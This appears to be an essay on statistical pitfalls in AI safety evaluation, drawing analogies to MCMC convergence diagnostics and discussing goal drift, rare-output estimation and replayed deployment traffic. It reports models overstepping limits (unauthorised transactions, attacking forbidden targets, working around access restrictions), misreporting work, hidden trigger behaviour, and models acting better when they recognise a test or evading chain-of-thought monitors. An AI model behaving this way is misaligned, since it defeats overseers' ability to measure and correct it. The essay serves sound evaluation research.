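An agent that looks stable from a clean start can behave differently from another starting point. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages in the simulation urged them to reduce emissions instead. They measured drift by how much of the budget was in stocks that served the wrong goal. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o mini drifted, but the newer models showed practically no drift.

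Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models GPT-4o mini's drifted history from the first 30 steps and had them continue from there. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, both of which had been stable from a clean start, generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal. Every model continued from the same drifted run, so the experiment shows that a bad history can have lasting effects but not how often agents encounter one.

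Part of the starting point's influence came from the text of the agent's conversation. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study of goal drift, found that agents became more likely to continue existing patterns as their histories grew longer. The state of the simulated world also carried over. In a variant where the goal changed partway through, many models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Those stocks would have stayed in the portfolio even if the agent's conversation had been cleared.

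An inherited history can also help. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found that a weaker model sometimes performed better when it took over a conversation from a stronger one, because the earlier turns had established a format that followed the instructions.

### Why evaluators should usually keep the opening turns

In MCMC, the order of the draws is a by-product of the algorithm. The analyst wants to estimate the target distribution, and early draws from a different distribution only interfere with that. But in deployment, a person reads the model's first reply and may act on it, so discarding that reply changes what is being estimated.

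*TAF-MED* (2026) shows how much an estimate can depend on which turns are counted. It studied 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users asked for medical guidance and said they meant to treat themselves. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies, an average of 47.5%. An evaluator who discarded the first turn as burn-in would report 58.0%, and one who tested only single prompts would report 26.4%. At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6% of conversations, which is the most relevant figure if one piece of bad advice can do harm that a later safe reply does not undo.

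Sampling more first replies would not reveal any of this because, like running many very short chains, it would only give a precise estimate of behaviour near the start. First-turn results can even rank models in the wrong order. One model in the study gave unsafe first replies less often than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% compared with 33.8%), but among conversations that began safely, it later gave unsafe guidance more often (96.2% compared with 70.9%).

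An evaluator can avoid the burn-in problem by scoring each complete conversation or agent run as one draw. The effect of the starting point is then part of the behaviour being measured. The runs must have openings and lengths similar to those in actual use, because extra sampling will not correct for unrepresentative ones.

Burn-in could still make sense for an agent that works continuously for months, if the evaluator wants to know how the agent behaves once established. The evaluator could apply Cowles and colleagues' remedy directly, using pilot runs to decide when the behaviour has settled and then measuring it in fresh runs. But Menon and colleagues' results suggest that the evaluator should also start some runs from bad histories to see whether the agent recovers.

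## Long runs that miss part of the distribution

The error bars and burn-in rules for MCMC assume that the run has visited every important part of the target distribution. If it has visited only some of them, the output can look stable even when the estimated average is far from the true one. Statisticians have proposed many checks for this problem, but none is fully reliable. Evaluators who sample independent answers from a model avoid the problem of a chain getting stuck in one region, but their tests can still miss behaviour that is very rare or that only unusual prompts trigger.

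### Pseudo-convergence

Geyer calls it pseudo-convergence when a chain seems to have reached its stationary distribution but has explored only part of it. This happens when moving between parts of the distribution takes many more steps than the run contains.

The two-state chain described earlier should be at A 25% of the time and at B 75% of the time. Suppose its program proposes a switch only once in a million steps on average. The stationary distribution stays the same, but a run of 10,000 steps that starts at A has a 99% chance of never leaving. If it never leaves, the estimated probability of A is 100%, and the estimated standard error is zero because every draw is identical.

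Some authors call this problem multimodality, because it often arises when a distribution has several peaks. Geyer avoids that name. Separate peaks cause no problem if the chain moves easily between them, and some of the most alarming cases involve discrete states, where it is unclear what counts as a peak.

Nick Polson devised a distribution that is especially hard for the Gibbs sampler. Its density is shaped like a witch's hat, with a broad flat brim and a narrow peak in the middle. The sampler redraws one coordinate at a time, so it can jump from the brim to the peak only when all the other coordinates already lie within the peak's range. Geyer pointed out in 1992 that the chance of this falls exponentially with the number of dimensions.

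Suppose that there are ten dimensions and that the peak covers only the middle tenth of the range of each but holds half of the total probability. A single update can reach the peak only if the other nine coordinates are all in their middle tenths, which has a probability of 10⁻⁹. A million passes through all ten coordinates would find the peak only about 1% of the time. The true probability that the first coordinate lies in its middle tenth is 55%, but a run that misses the peak would give an estimate of 10%. A hundred shorter runs from random starting points would almost certainly all give the same wrong figure.

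The witch's hat is artificial, but a standard model from physics causes similar trouble. The Ising model describes a grid of sites, each in one of two states, in which neighbouring sites tend to match. Gelman and Rubin (1990), in *On the Routine Use of Markov Chains for Simulation*, ran the Gibbs sampler on a grid of 100 by 100 sites and recorded the correlation r across the grid after each step. They started one run of 2,000 steps at r = 0, and r seemed to level off after about a thousand steps. The first 500 steps had also looked settled when plotted alone, but later steps showed that r had not settled by then. A second, equally long run started at r = 1 and looked just as stable, but around a different value.

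Gelman and Rubin sent their account as a note to statisticians at Bell Labs, telling them to hold the two plots up to the light, one over the other. According to theory, r should follow a single bell curve with a mean of about 0.85 or 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.01. The cause was therefore a slow-moving chain rather than separate peaks in r, and no one could notice the slowness from one run.

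### The R̂ statistic

Gelman and Rubin proposed running several chains from widely separated starting points and checking whether they become indistinguishable. Gelman, in *Inference and Monitoring Convergence*, explains how to measure this. Suppose that there are m chains with n draws each after burn-in. Let ψ̄ᵢ be the average of chain i for some quantity of interest, and ψ̄ the average over all chains. The variance between the chain averages is

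B/n = [(ψ̄₁ − ψ̄)² + (ψ̄₂ − ψ̄)² + … + (ψ̄ₘ − ψ̄)²] / (m − 1)

Let W be the average of the variances within the chains. W underestimates the variance of the target as long as each chain has covered only part of it. A second estimate adds the differences between chains:

V = W × (n − 1)/n + B/n

V is too large if the starting points were more spread out than the target. The two estimates approach the true variance from opposite sides, so the user can watch the ratio

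R̂ = √(V/W)

fall towards 1. Gelman usually kept running until R̂ was below 1.1 or 1.2 for every quantity of interest.

For example, if two chains of 1,000 draws each have a variance of 1 and their averages are 0 and 3, B/n is 4.5, V is about 5.5 and R̂ is 2.3. If the averages are 0 and 0.1, R̂ is 1.002.

Gelman gives a real example from a model of how a chemical moves through the body. Two runs of 1,000 steps each looked well behaved separately, but R̂ was about 5. Gelman did not know whether the cause was the model, the program or a slow chain. Several times in that project, disagreement between chains had led the researchers to a flaw in the model or a programming error. Researchers can also use R̂ without judging plots by eye, and Gelman's group had used it to monitor more than a hundred quantities in a single problem.

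But R̂ only compares the chains with each other. If they all start in the same part of the distribution and stay there, their averages will be similar and R̂ will be close to 1.

### One long run or several

Geyer accepted that runs are too short if they disagree, but wrote in 1992 that "no comfort should be taken from the agreement of multiple runs". Agreement is informative only if at least one chain started in each part of the distribution where a chain could get stuck, and users generally don't know where those parts are. Gelman and Rubin recommended first finding the distribution's peaks with an optimisation program, then spreading the starting points around them. Geyer replied that a search for peaks can also miss some, and that even a distribution with one peak can have a shape that makes such starting points useless.

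Geyer preferred to put all the computing time into one long run, which has a better chance of leaving the region where it began. He later described users whose samplers seemed to be converging until, after weeks of running, they found a new region and the distribution of the samples changed radically. Someone who felt obliged to make hundreds of runs could not have let any of them continue for weeks. He recommended running a sampler at least overnight and, only slightly in jest, suggested starting a run when submitting a paper and stopping it when the referees' reports arrive.

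Gelman and Rubin objected that a single run provides no measure of what it has missed, and Geyer's mistake with their example supports them. His million-step run with the wrong prior showed no sign of the error, but a run that started with one of the variances at 10⁻⁶ exposed it. Geyer acknowledged that a different starting point might have revealed the error, but added that it might not have unless someone was looking for trouble near zero.

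Geyer was unimpressed by the Ising example. Gelman recalls in *A tale of two discussion papers* that Geyer thought everyone knew the model was difficult and only a fool would run a Gibbs sampler on it for 2,000 steps. Gelman replies that he was "just the kind of knucklehead" who might do so, which was why he wanted a practical check. This fits Gelman's later view that he and Geyer had different problems in mind. Geyer's included calculating the normalising constants of complicated distributions, for which he wanted direct evidence that the chain had explored everything.

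Geyer was right that agreement between chains proves little. Comparing chains can give false reassurance, but it can still catch many failures, and it would have caught the Ising failure immediately. In the 1992 comments by Gelman, Rubin and colleagues on Geweke's method, Polson and Roberts recommend several runs, which are slightly less efficient but show more about the chain. The two approaches compete only for computing time, so a user with enough processors can make several long runs.

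### Cowles and Carlin's review

Cowles and Carlin (1996), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Convergence Diagnostics*, reviewed 13 checks and concluded that all of them can miss the problems they were designed to detect. Gelfand and Smith's "thick felt-tip pen test" was an early favourite. The user plotted the estimated distribution at two points in the run, perhaps five steps apart, and declared convergence if the curves differed by less than the width of the pen. A slow chain passes easily because it changes little in five steps, whether or not it has converged.

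In one of their tests, Cowles and Carlin mixed two three-dimensional normal distributions in equal proportions. They ran nine chains of 1,000 steps from a range of starting points, and every chain stayed near one peak. With chains at both peaks, R̂ was 6.09. For the four chains with the highest starting values, all stuck at the same peak, it was 1.08, which would have passed Gelman's threshold even though they had missed half of the distribution. Geweke's check, which uses one chain at a time, also detected no problem in any of the four.

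Cowles and Carlin took a middle course between Geyer's position and Gelman and Rubin's. They usually ran three to five chains from dispersed starting points, overlaid their plots, and checked R̂ and the autocorrelations. They also advised learning as much as possible about the target before running any chain. They considered it unsafe to leave the decision to a computer, and admitted that this disappointed people who, like them, had hoped for fully automatic Bayesian software. Mathematical bounds on the number of steps would be more rigorous, but most of those available in 1996 were orders of magnitude larger than anyone could run.

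Geyer argues that no check can work if the user knows nothing about the chain except its output. The only perfect check he recognises is perfect sampling, which uses a Markov chain to produce exact, independent draws from the target distribution. A large enough sample of such draws will not miss any part of the distribution that has appreciable probability. But the method requires a theoretical understanding of the chain that users seldom have.

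### Behaviour that does not appear in the test

Language models provide exact, independent draws without any of this theory. If half of a model's answers to a prompt were of a certain kind, the chance that 20 answers would include none of them would be about one in a million, whereas a stuck chain can miss half of its target indefinitely. An independent sample of reasonable size can miss only behaviour that is uncommon in the sampled population, and there is a simple formula for how common that behaviour could be.

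Suppose that 1,000 independent draws contain no case of a behaviour whose probability is p. The chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.299%

If n draws produce no cases, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher than this bound, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nothing. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

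A bound of 0.3% is weak for a widely used model, because it allows up to 3,000 cases in a million uses. The evaluator needs about three million draws without a case to lower the bound to one in a million.

The rule also assumes that the draws are independent. If the 1,000 answers are ten answers to each of 100 prompts, and each prompt either always triggers the behaviour or never does, they count as only 100 draws. The bound rises to about 3%, or 30,000 cases in a million uses. An imperfect judge raises the bound further, doubling it if the judge recognises only half of the cases.

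More draws cannot extend the bound to prompts outside the sampled population, or to a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a particular ten-word string that practically never occurs in ordinary use. Testing a million ordinary prompts would reveal no misbehaviour, and the bound of three in a million would be correct for ordinary prompts. But anyone who knew the string could trigger the misbehaviour every time. The trigger is like the peak of the witch's hat, except that its probability depends on who is using the model.

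Evaluators can also search for such triggers. Finding one shows that the behaviour is possible but not how often it occurs, and failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how risk grows as people use a model more. It starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. When the behaviour is a particular output, an evaluator with access to the token probabilities can calculate this chance even if it is far too small to show up in samples. The evaluator still does not know how large it might be for prompts outside the test.

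Extreme value theory describes how the largest value in a sample tends to grow with the sample's size. Hydrologists use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. In a made-up example, a language model has a one in 100 million chance of producing the behaviour on the riskiest of 100 prompts, one in a million on the riskiest of 1,000, and one in 10,000 on the riskiest of 10,000. If the pattern continued, the model would produce the behaviour about 1% of the time on the riskiest of 100,000 prompts. Testers could find this trend without seeing the behaviour once.

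The forecast depends on the trend continuing and on future prompts resembling those in the test. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries are representative for many kinds of risk, and suggest small beta tests as another source of queries. A developer could also track the highest elicitation probability during deployment and update the forecast. The researchers leave two tasks to later work, adding uncertainty estimates and modelling whether the test prompts capture the tail of the distribution. The method would fail on a secret trigger phrase if prompts without the phrase gave no hint of its effect.

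### Importance sampling and activation extrapolation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate probabilities too small for ordinary sampling. They estimated how often a random input would make a small model produce a particular rare token. The models always chose the most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the inputs.

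One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the rare output is more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model misbehaves only if the input starts with a certain token, as one in a million inputs does. The evaluator can make half of the inputs start with it. Each of these inputs is then 500,000 times more common than in the original distribution, so it receives a weight of 1/500,000. If 300 out of 1,000 inputs lead to the misbehaviour, its estimated probability is 0.3/500,000, or six in ten million. Ordinary sampling would typically need more than a million inputs to find even one case.

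A suitable distribution is hard to find. If the altered inputs never trigger the behaviour, the estimate is zero, however common the behaviour is on other inputs.

Activation extrapolation uses the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates its output. The evaluator records the activations for many ordinary inputs and fits a distribution to them or to the scores they produce. One version splits each set of activations into a part that makes the rare token more likely and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. With 65,536 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion combinations, some of which may produce the token even though none of the original inputs did. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which isn't generally true in a language model.

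Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation and that both beat ordinary sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same benchmark and found that activation extrapolation did better than importance sampling. They tested three models, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of input. The target tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the target token, so its estimate was zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

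Differences in scoring probably explain much of the reversal. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu scored unadjusted estimates with a measure that gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty. They also fixed a bug in the public code for activation extrapolation, which improved its results.

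Importance sampling may be more useful for whole answers to a known prompt. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues, who altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model and reweighted the results. This took far fewer samples than ordinary sampling from the original model.

### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method based on adaptive multilevel splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. The program starts with 2,000 sets of activations from ordinary inputs and scores each by how close it is to producing the target token. It sets a threshold that 40% of them pass, discards the rest, and copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again. A Markov chain then moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that would take its score below the threshold. The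 program raises the threshold and repeats these steps until the activations produce the target token.

The estimated probability is the product of the fractions that survived each round. If 40% survive each round, an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds, because 0.4²³ is about 0.7 in a billion.

The table shows each method's average error, measured by a score that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally. ITGIS and MHIS are two versions of importance sampling, and MHIS uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm to search for inputs.

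| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (ITGIS) | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Importance sampling (MHIS) | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| Activation extrapolation | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 |

Splitting had the lowest average error for all three models, though it nearly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. It also took about 300 to 400 times as long. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily, activation extrapolation did better on all three models, because most of its errors were overestimates. Someone assessing a catastrophic risk might prefer it for that reason.

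The reference values are themselves sampling estimates, made by running the models on 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with a probability of one in a billion would occur about four times in that sample, so its reference value has a relative standard error of about 48%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the least reliable reference values, splitting no longer beat activation extrapolation on every model, although it kept its advantage when they gave the rarest remaining tokens more weight.

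### Old objections to the new Markov chains

Splitting brings back most of the objections to MCMC. Copies of the same survivor are correlated until the chain has moved them apart, so 2,000 sets of activations may carry much less information than 2,000 independent ones. In each round, the program uses the first 126 of its 900 steps for burn-in and for adjusting how far the chain moves. The error of the final estimate has no simple formula, so Parulekar and Liu had to repeat runs to see how much the results varied.

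The program can also lose part of the distribution. Suppose two separate groups of activations lead to the target token, but one scores poorly in the early rounds. The program may discard that whole group before its scores rise, and the chain may never find it again. The estimate would then be too low, and other runs might miss the same group.

Parulekar and Liu looked for signs of poor mixing. The chains accepted close to the intended 57% of proposed moves. In the runs they examined, the correlation between successive scores faded within tens of steps, far fewer than the 900 available. They also ran the method five times on each of 264 targets. The five estimates for each target usually agreed closely, but some estimates were at least a thousand times too low.

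The chains seem to have explored their target distribution properly, but that distribution was wrong. Parulekar and Liu did not know the exact distribution of the model's activations, so they fitted a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. The estimates were very sensitive to this choice. In a test on 12 tokens with the hardest kind of input, 11 estimates were at least a thousand times too low when the fitted curve was a normal distribution. One was that low with the tails used in the main experiments, and none were with still heavier tails.

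Longer runs, more chains or a lower R̂ would not have revealed this error, because they can only show whether a chain has reached its own stationary distribution. Parulekar and Liu found it by comparing their estimates with billions of direct samples, which was feasible only because the models were tiny. For a large model, an evaluator could at least test the method on behaviour common enough to count directly, but success there would not guarantee that the fitted distribution is accurate further into the tail.

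The experiments are also far from ordinary use, because the inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens and each target was a single token. Some activations the chain visits may not correspond to any text a user could type. Parulekar and Liu mention that Dorman and colleagues instead use MCMC to sample rare complete answers. This avoids artificial activations, but the chain has to move through the space of possible texts. Very different answers may show the same rare behaviour, and a chain that finds one may take a long time to reach the others.

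## Whether the samples come from the distribution that matters

An MCMC user writes down the target distribution, and theory guarantees that a suitable chain will converge to it. An evaluator of AI models has no formula for the distribution that matters. The answers come from the prompts, settings and software used in the test, but the evaluator usually wants to know how the model behaves for other people under other conditions. The comparison between the two fields is weakest here, although MCMC users have sometimes run chains for target distributions that did not exist.

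### Chains with no target

Bayesians sometimes use an improper prior, one that can't be scaled to add up to 1, such as a flat prior over all positive numbers. This often does no harm, because the posterior is still proper once the data are included, but sometimes the posterior is improper too.

In the school example, let v be the variance between schools, and give it the prior 1/v. As v approaches zero, the model becomes one where all schools have the same average, and the likelihood approaches a positive constant c. Near zero, the posterior therefore looks like c/v. The area under this curve between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁵ is about 11.5c, and each further factor of 10⁵ toward zero adds the same area. The total is infinite, so there is no posterior distribution. But each step of the Gibbs sampler still draws from an ordinary distribution, so the program runs normally.

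Geyer used a wrong prior when he reran Gelman and Rubin's example in 1992, and it had the same effect. He put flat priors on the inverses of two parameters that measure variation, instead of on the parameters themselves. This gave infinite weight to values of the parameters near zero. He discovered the error only after writing his reply to the paper's discussants.

His million-step run did not reveal the problem because it stayed in a region that, he wrote, "looks very much like the posterior for the correct prior". A run shrank to zero only if it started far below any value that the correct posterior would produce. In the body of the same paper, he had cited a million-step run as evidence that an apparent second peak in this example was not real.

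Other researchers made the same mistake, as Hobert and Casella showed in *The Effect of Improper Priors on Gibbs Sampling* (1996). They simulated 35 observations in seven groups and used the 1/v prior for both variances. To give any problems time to appear, they ran the Gibbs sampler for 15,000 steps, then plotted the next 1,000 draws. The plots looked reasonable. In another run, they started the between-group variance at 10⁻⁵⁰. After 20,000 steps it had fallen to about 10⁻¹²², but by the millionth step it had returned to plausible values.

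Hobert and Casella listed several published analyses with this fault. One was the 1990 paper in which Gelfand, Smith and two co-authors praised the sampler's "hidden" efficiency. Two others, co-written by Gianola of "Gibbs for Pigs", were on animal breeding. In the first, the researchers knew that their posterior was improper but saw no sign of it in the output. In the second, they recommended flat priors as a remedy without proving that flat priors work.

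Hobert and Casella proved which priors do work. For a model like the school example, suppose that there are k groups and n observations. Let the prior on the between-group variance be v raised to the power −(a + 1), and let the prior on the within-group variance have the same form with b in place of a. The posterior is proper exactly when

a < 0,  k > 1 − 2a  and  n > 1 − 2a − 2b

The 1/v prior has a = 0, so it gives an improper posterior however much data the analyst collects. A flat prior has a = −1 and needs at least four groups, because three leave too much weight on very large variances. *Convergence analysis of the Gibbs sampler for Bayesian general linear mixed models* (Román and Hobert, 2012) gives a condition only slightly stricter than propriety that also guarantees valid standard errors.

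Hobert and Casella had little success detecting improper posteriors from a chain's output. Their diagnostics usually worked only when something was obviously wrong with the chain, and standard convergence checks assume that the chain has a distribution to converge to. Hobert and Casella advised users to prove that the posterior is proper before starting, or to use proper priors. This advice fully answers the objection to MCMC, but following it requires a formula for the target distribution.

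### What an evaluation samples from

An evaluator's samples come from a combination of prompts, model version, temperature, tools, instructions and serving software. Changing any of these can change the rate.

A refusal rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would be meaningless without the configuration tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants, all with the same underlying model, tested before the November 2026 release. One early variant, with its external biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout.

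Instructions can matter almost as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for an earlier model, includes tests in simulated workplace software. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. The rate fell to 7.4% when OpenAI added the standard instructions on when to ask for the user's approval. Users get those instructions by default, so the lower figure is closer to their situation.

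The order of the options in a question can change the answers. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares human survey respondents with models that stand in for them. When the researchers reversed the options in a question about attention to politics, the share of people choosing one answer fell by 4.4 percentage points. The share fell by 10.6 points for a Mistral model and moved by half a point or less for models from OpenAI and Qwen. Rewording questions had little effect in another of the benchmark's tests, where people gave matching answers about 85% of the time and eight of the nine models did so every time.

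An evaluator can't assume that one model is insensitive to details such as the order of options just because other models are. Randomising the order would average out its effect, but the evaluator would then be estimating the average rate over all orders rather than the rate under one order, and that average may not match what users see.

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all variation. The program then always picks the token with the highest score, but each score is a sum of many rounded numbers, and the order of addition affects the rounding. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers process requests from different customers in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of addition. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference in rounding can change which one the program picks, and therefore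 the rest of the answer.

Answers at temperature zero may therefore depend on how busy the service is. The very high within-prompt correlations in Didenko and colleagues' study suggest that this effect is often small. But a single run at temperature zero is still a random draw, and the provider controls part of the randomness.

### Precise estimates of the wrong rate

The error of an estimate has two parts:

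estimate − wanted rate = sampling error + (rate under test conditions − wanted rate)

Drawing more samples reduces sampling error, but not the error from testing on the wrong mix of tasks. Suppose a model misreports its work in 0.5% of simple tasks and 8% of difficult ones, and 10% of users' tasks are difficult. The rate across users' tasks is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.25%. If an evaluator independently draws 100,000 tasks from a distribution in which half are difficult, the expected result is 4.25%, with a 95% interval of about 4.1% to 4.4%. Ten million tasks would narrow the interval to a tenth of this width, but it would still exclude the true rate.

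A random sample of only 1,000 real tasks would have a standard error of 0.35 points, less than an eighth of the large test's 3-point error. Treating the test's prompts as random rather than fixed would not help, because doing so accounts only for chance in choosing prompts from the test's own population.

An evaluator who knows that 10% of real tasks are difficult can weight the two kinds of task accordingly and recover the true figure of 1.25%. This correction works only if the difficult tasks in the test are like the difficult tasks in use. Developers often deliberately choose harder ones for the test because they reveal more faults. OpenAI built one set of safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

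The table shows results from the GPT-6 Astra system card for two models in several tests.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a forbidden target during extremely hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Unintended outcomes in workplace software, without the approval instructions | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with the approval instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
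| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

These tests measure different behaviours, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The newer model behaves better in all of them, but how much better varies widely. In workplace software, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 5.5 times GPT-6 Astra's without the approval instructions and 2.7 times with them. A test can therefore rank two models correctly and still give a poor estimate of the difference users will notice.

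The last row comes closest to measuring how often a behaviour occurs in actual use. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs. If the tasks are independent, the Wilson interval for the rate is 0.045% to 0.088%. OpenAI cautions that the result applies mainly to use inside the company, because outside customers set different tasks.

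### Models that recognise a test

Drawing samples from a posterior distribution does not change the distribution. A language model, however, may behave differently if the prompt looks like a test, and this problem has no counterpart in MCMC. Suppose that a model misbehaves with probability p when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share w of the test prompts, the evaluator will on average measure

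(1 − w) × p

With p = 2% and w = 0.9, the measured rate is 0.2%. Asking each question a thousand times would make this estimate very precise, but it would still be 0.2%.

In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI looked for signs of evaluation awareness in each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. These signs appeared in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and 0.76% of the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed these signs, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set.

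This is useful evidence that voiced suspicion does not explain the improvement, but it can't rule out suspicion that a model does not write down. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

OpenAI puts more weight on a direct test of realism. It showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of runs, one original and one replayed, and asked which was real. GPT-5.6 Sol chose GPT-6 Astra's replayed run 42.6% of the time, where a perfect imitation would score 50%. The replays were fairly convincing to GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6 Astra may detect cues that GPT-5.6 Sol misses. A better comparison would be how often GPT-6 Astra's outputs express suspicion in real use, because the 0.76% figure comes from other models.

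Suspicion may matter more in the hacking test, where GPT-6 Astra never attacked the forbidden target. OpenAI found significantly more reasoning about grading and monitoring there than in the replayed tasks. Most of it was about whether the tasks were deliberately impossible. OpenAI suggests treating tests with a lot of this reasoning like tests whose questions appeared in the model's training data. It also warns that the absence of attacks does not show that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

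OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the later model's system card. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. The two models had similar results on most alignment tests, but Mowshowitz argues that this means the developers are losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as awareness grows.

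The formula above shows how this could happen. If the measured rate stays at 1% while w rises from 0.1 to 0.5, p rises from 1.1% to 2%. But the formula holds only if a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and similar scores alone don't establish that. OpenAI points out that the bias can also run the other way, since a model may be careless if it thinks it is in a toy environment. Mowshowitz says it is safe to assume that, without a change of course, future versions will always be aware of evaluations. That is possible, but two successive models are weak evidence for a claim about all future versions.

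### Replaying real conversations

Taking test prompts from actual use can reduce both problems. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes identifying details and the last reply, and has the new model write that reply instead. The company then counts how often the new replies show each kind of bad behaviour.

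The research used about 1.3 million conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, and it made similar predictions in retrospect for other models. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. For behaviours whose frequency changed substantially with a new model, the method predicted the new rates much better than OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult prompts.

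The models also rarely classified the replayed conversations as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as tests, compared with almost all of the material from traditional evaluations.

OpenAI separated two causes of the remaining error, distortion from the simulation and changes in users' prompts. It measured the first by replaying a released model's own conversations, so that the prompts and the model were both right, and the second by comparing old prompts with those users sent after a release. Distortion from the simulation caused much of the error, especially the largest errors, and OpenAI expects it to be the easier problem to fix. Changes in prompts will still cause some error, since people may use a more capable model for tasks they never gave the old one.

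Agents are harder to replay because their files, websites and tools change. OpenAI used a second model to imitate the tools' responses. When it gave that model more information, including the original run and the code as it stood at the time, a judge mistook simulated GPT-5.5 runs for real ones 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. The rate for GPT-6 Astra was lower, at 42.6%, which suggests that realism has to be checked again for each model.

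The method regenerates a single reply, so it does not follow a new model's own mistakes through a long conversation. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. But elsewhere OpenAI says it learned from incidents with a model built for long tasks that a useful evaluation should match the length of real runs. Replaying also can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

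Outside evaluators usually can't access private conversations. When OpenAI used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. An outsider could therefore get a rough estimate, though a developer can still get a more accurate one.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) treats simulation results as forecasts. A developer states the rates it expects before release and compares them with what happens afterwards. This tests all the assumptions from prompts to scoring, which an error bar cannot do. The comparison comes too late to prevent harm from that model, but it shows how much to trust the next forecast.

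### One set of answers, several rates

An evaluator can sample from the right distribution and still report the wrong quantity. Suppose two models each answer 97% of questions correctly. The first has a 97% chance of being right on every question, while the second gets the same 97 out of 100 questions right every time and always fails the other three. If each model answers every question four times, the first is right all four times on 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of questions and at least once on practically all of them. For the second, both figures are 97%. Someone who can check the answers and try again would prefer the first model, while someone who automates a task without checking would prefer the second.

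In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, and 100% when one success in several attempts was enough. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%.

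The gap between the lenient and the strict score was at least 7.6 points for every model and reached 80.1 points for one. The scores measure different things a user might care about, so the evaluator has to choose among them before calling any one the model's reliability.

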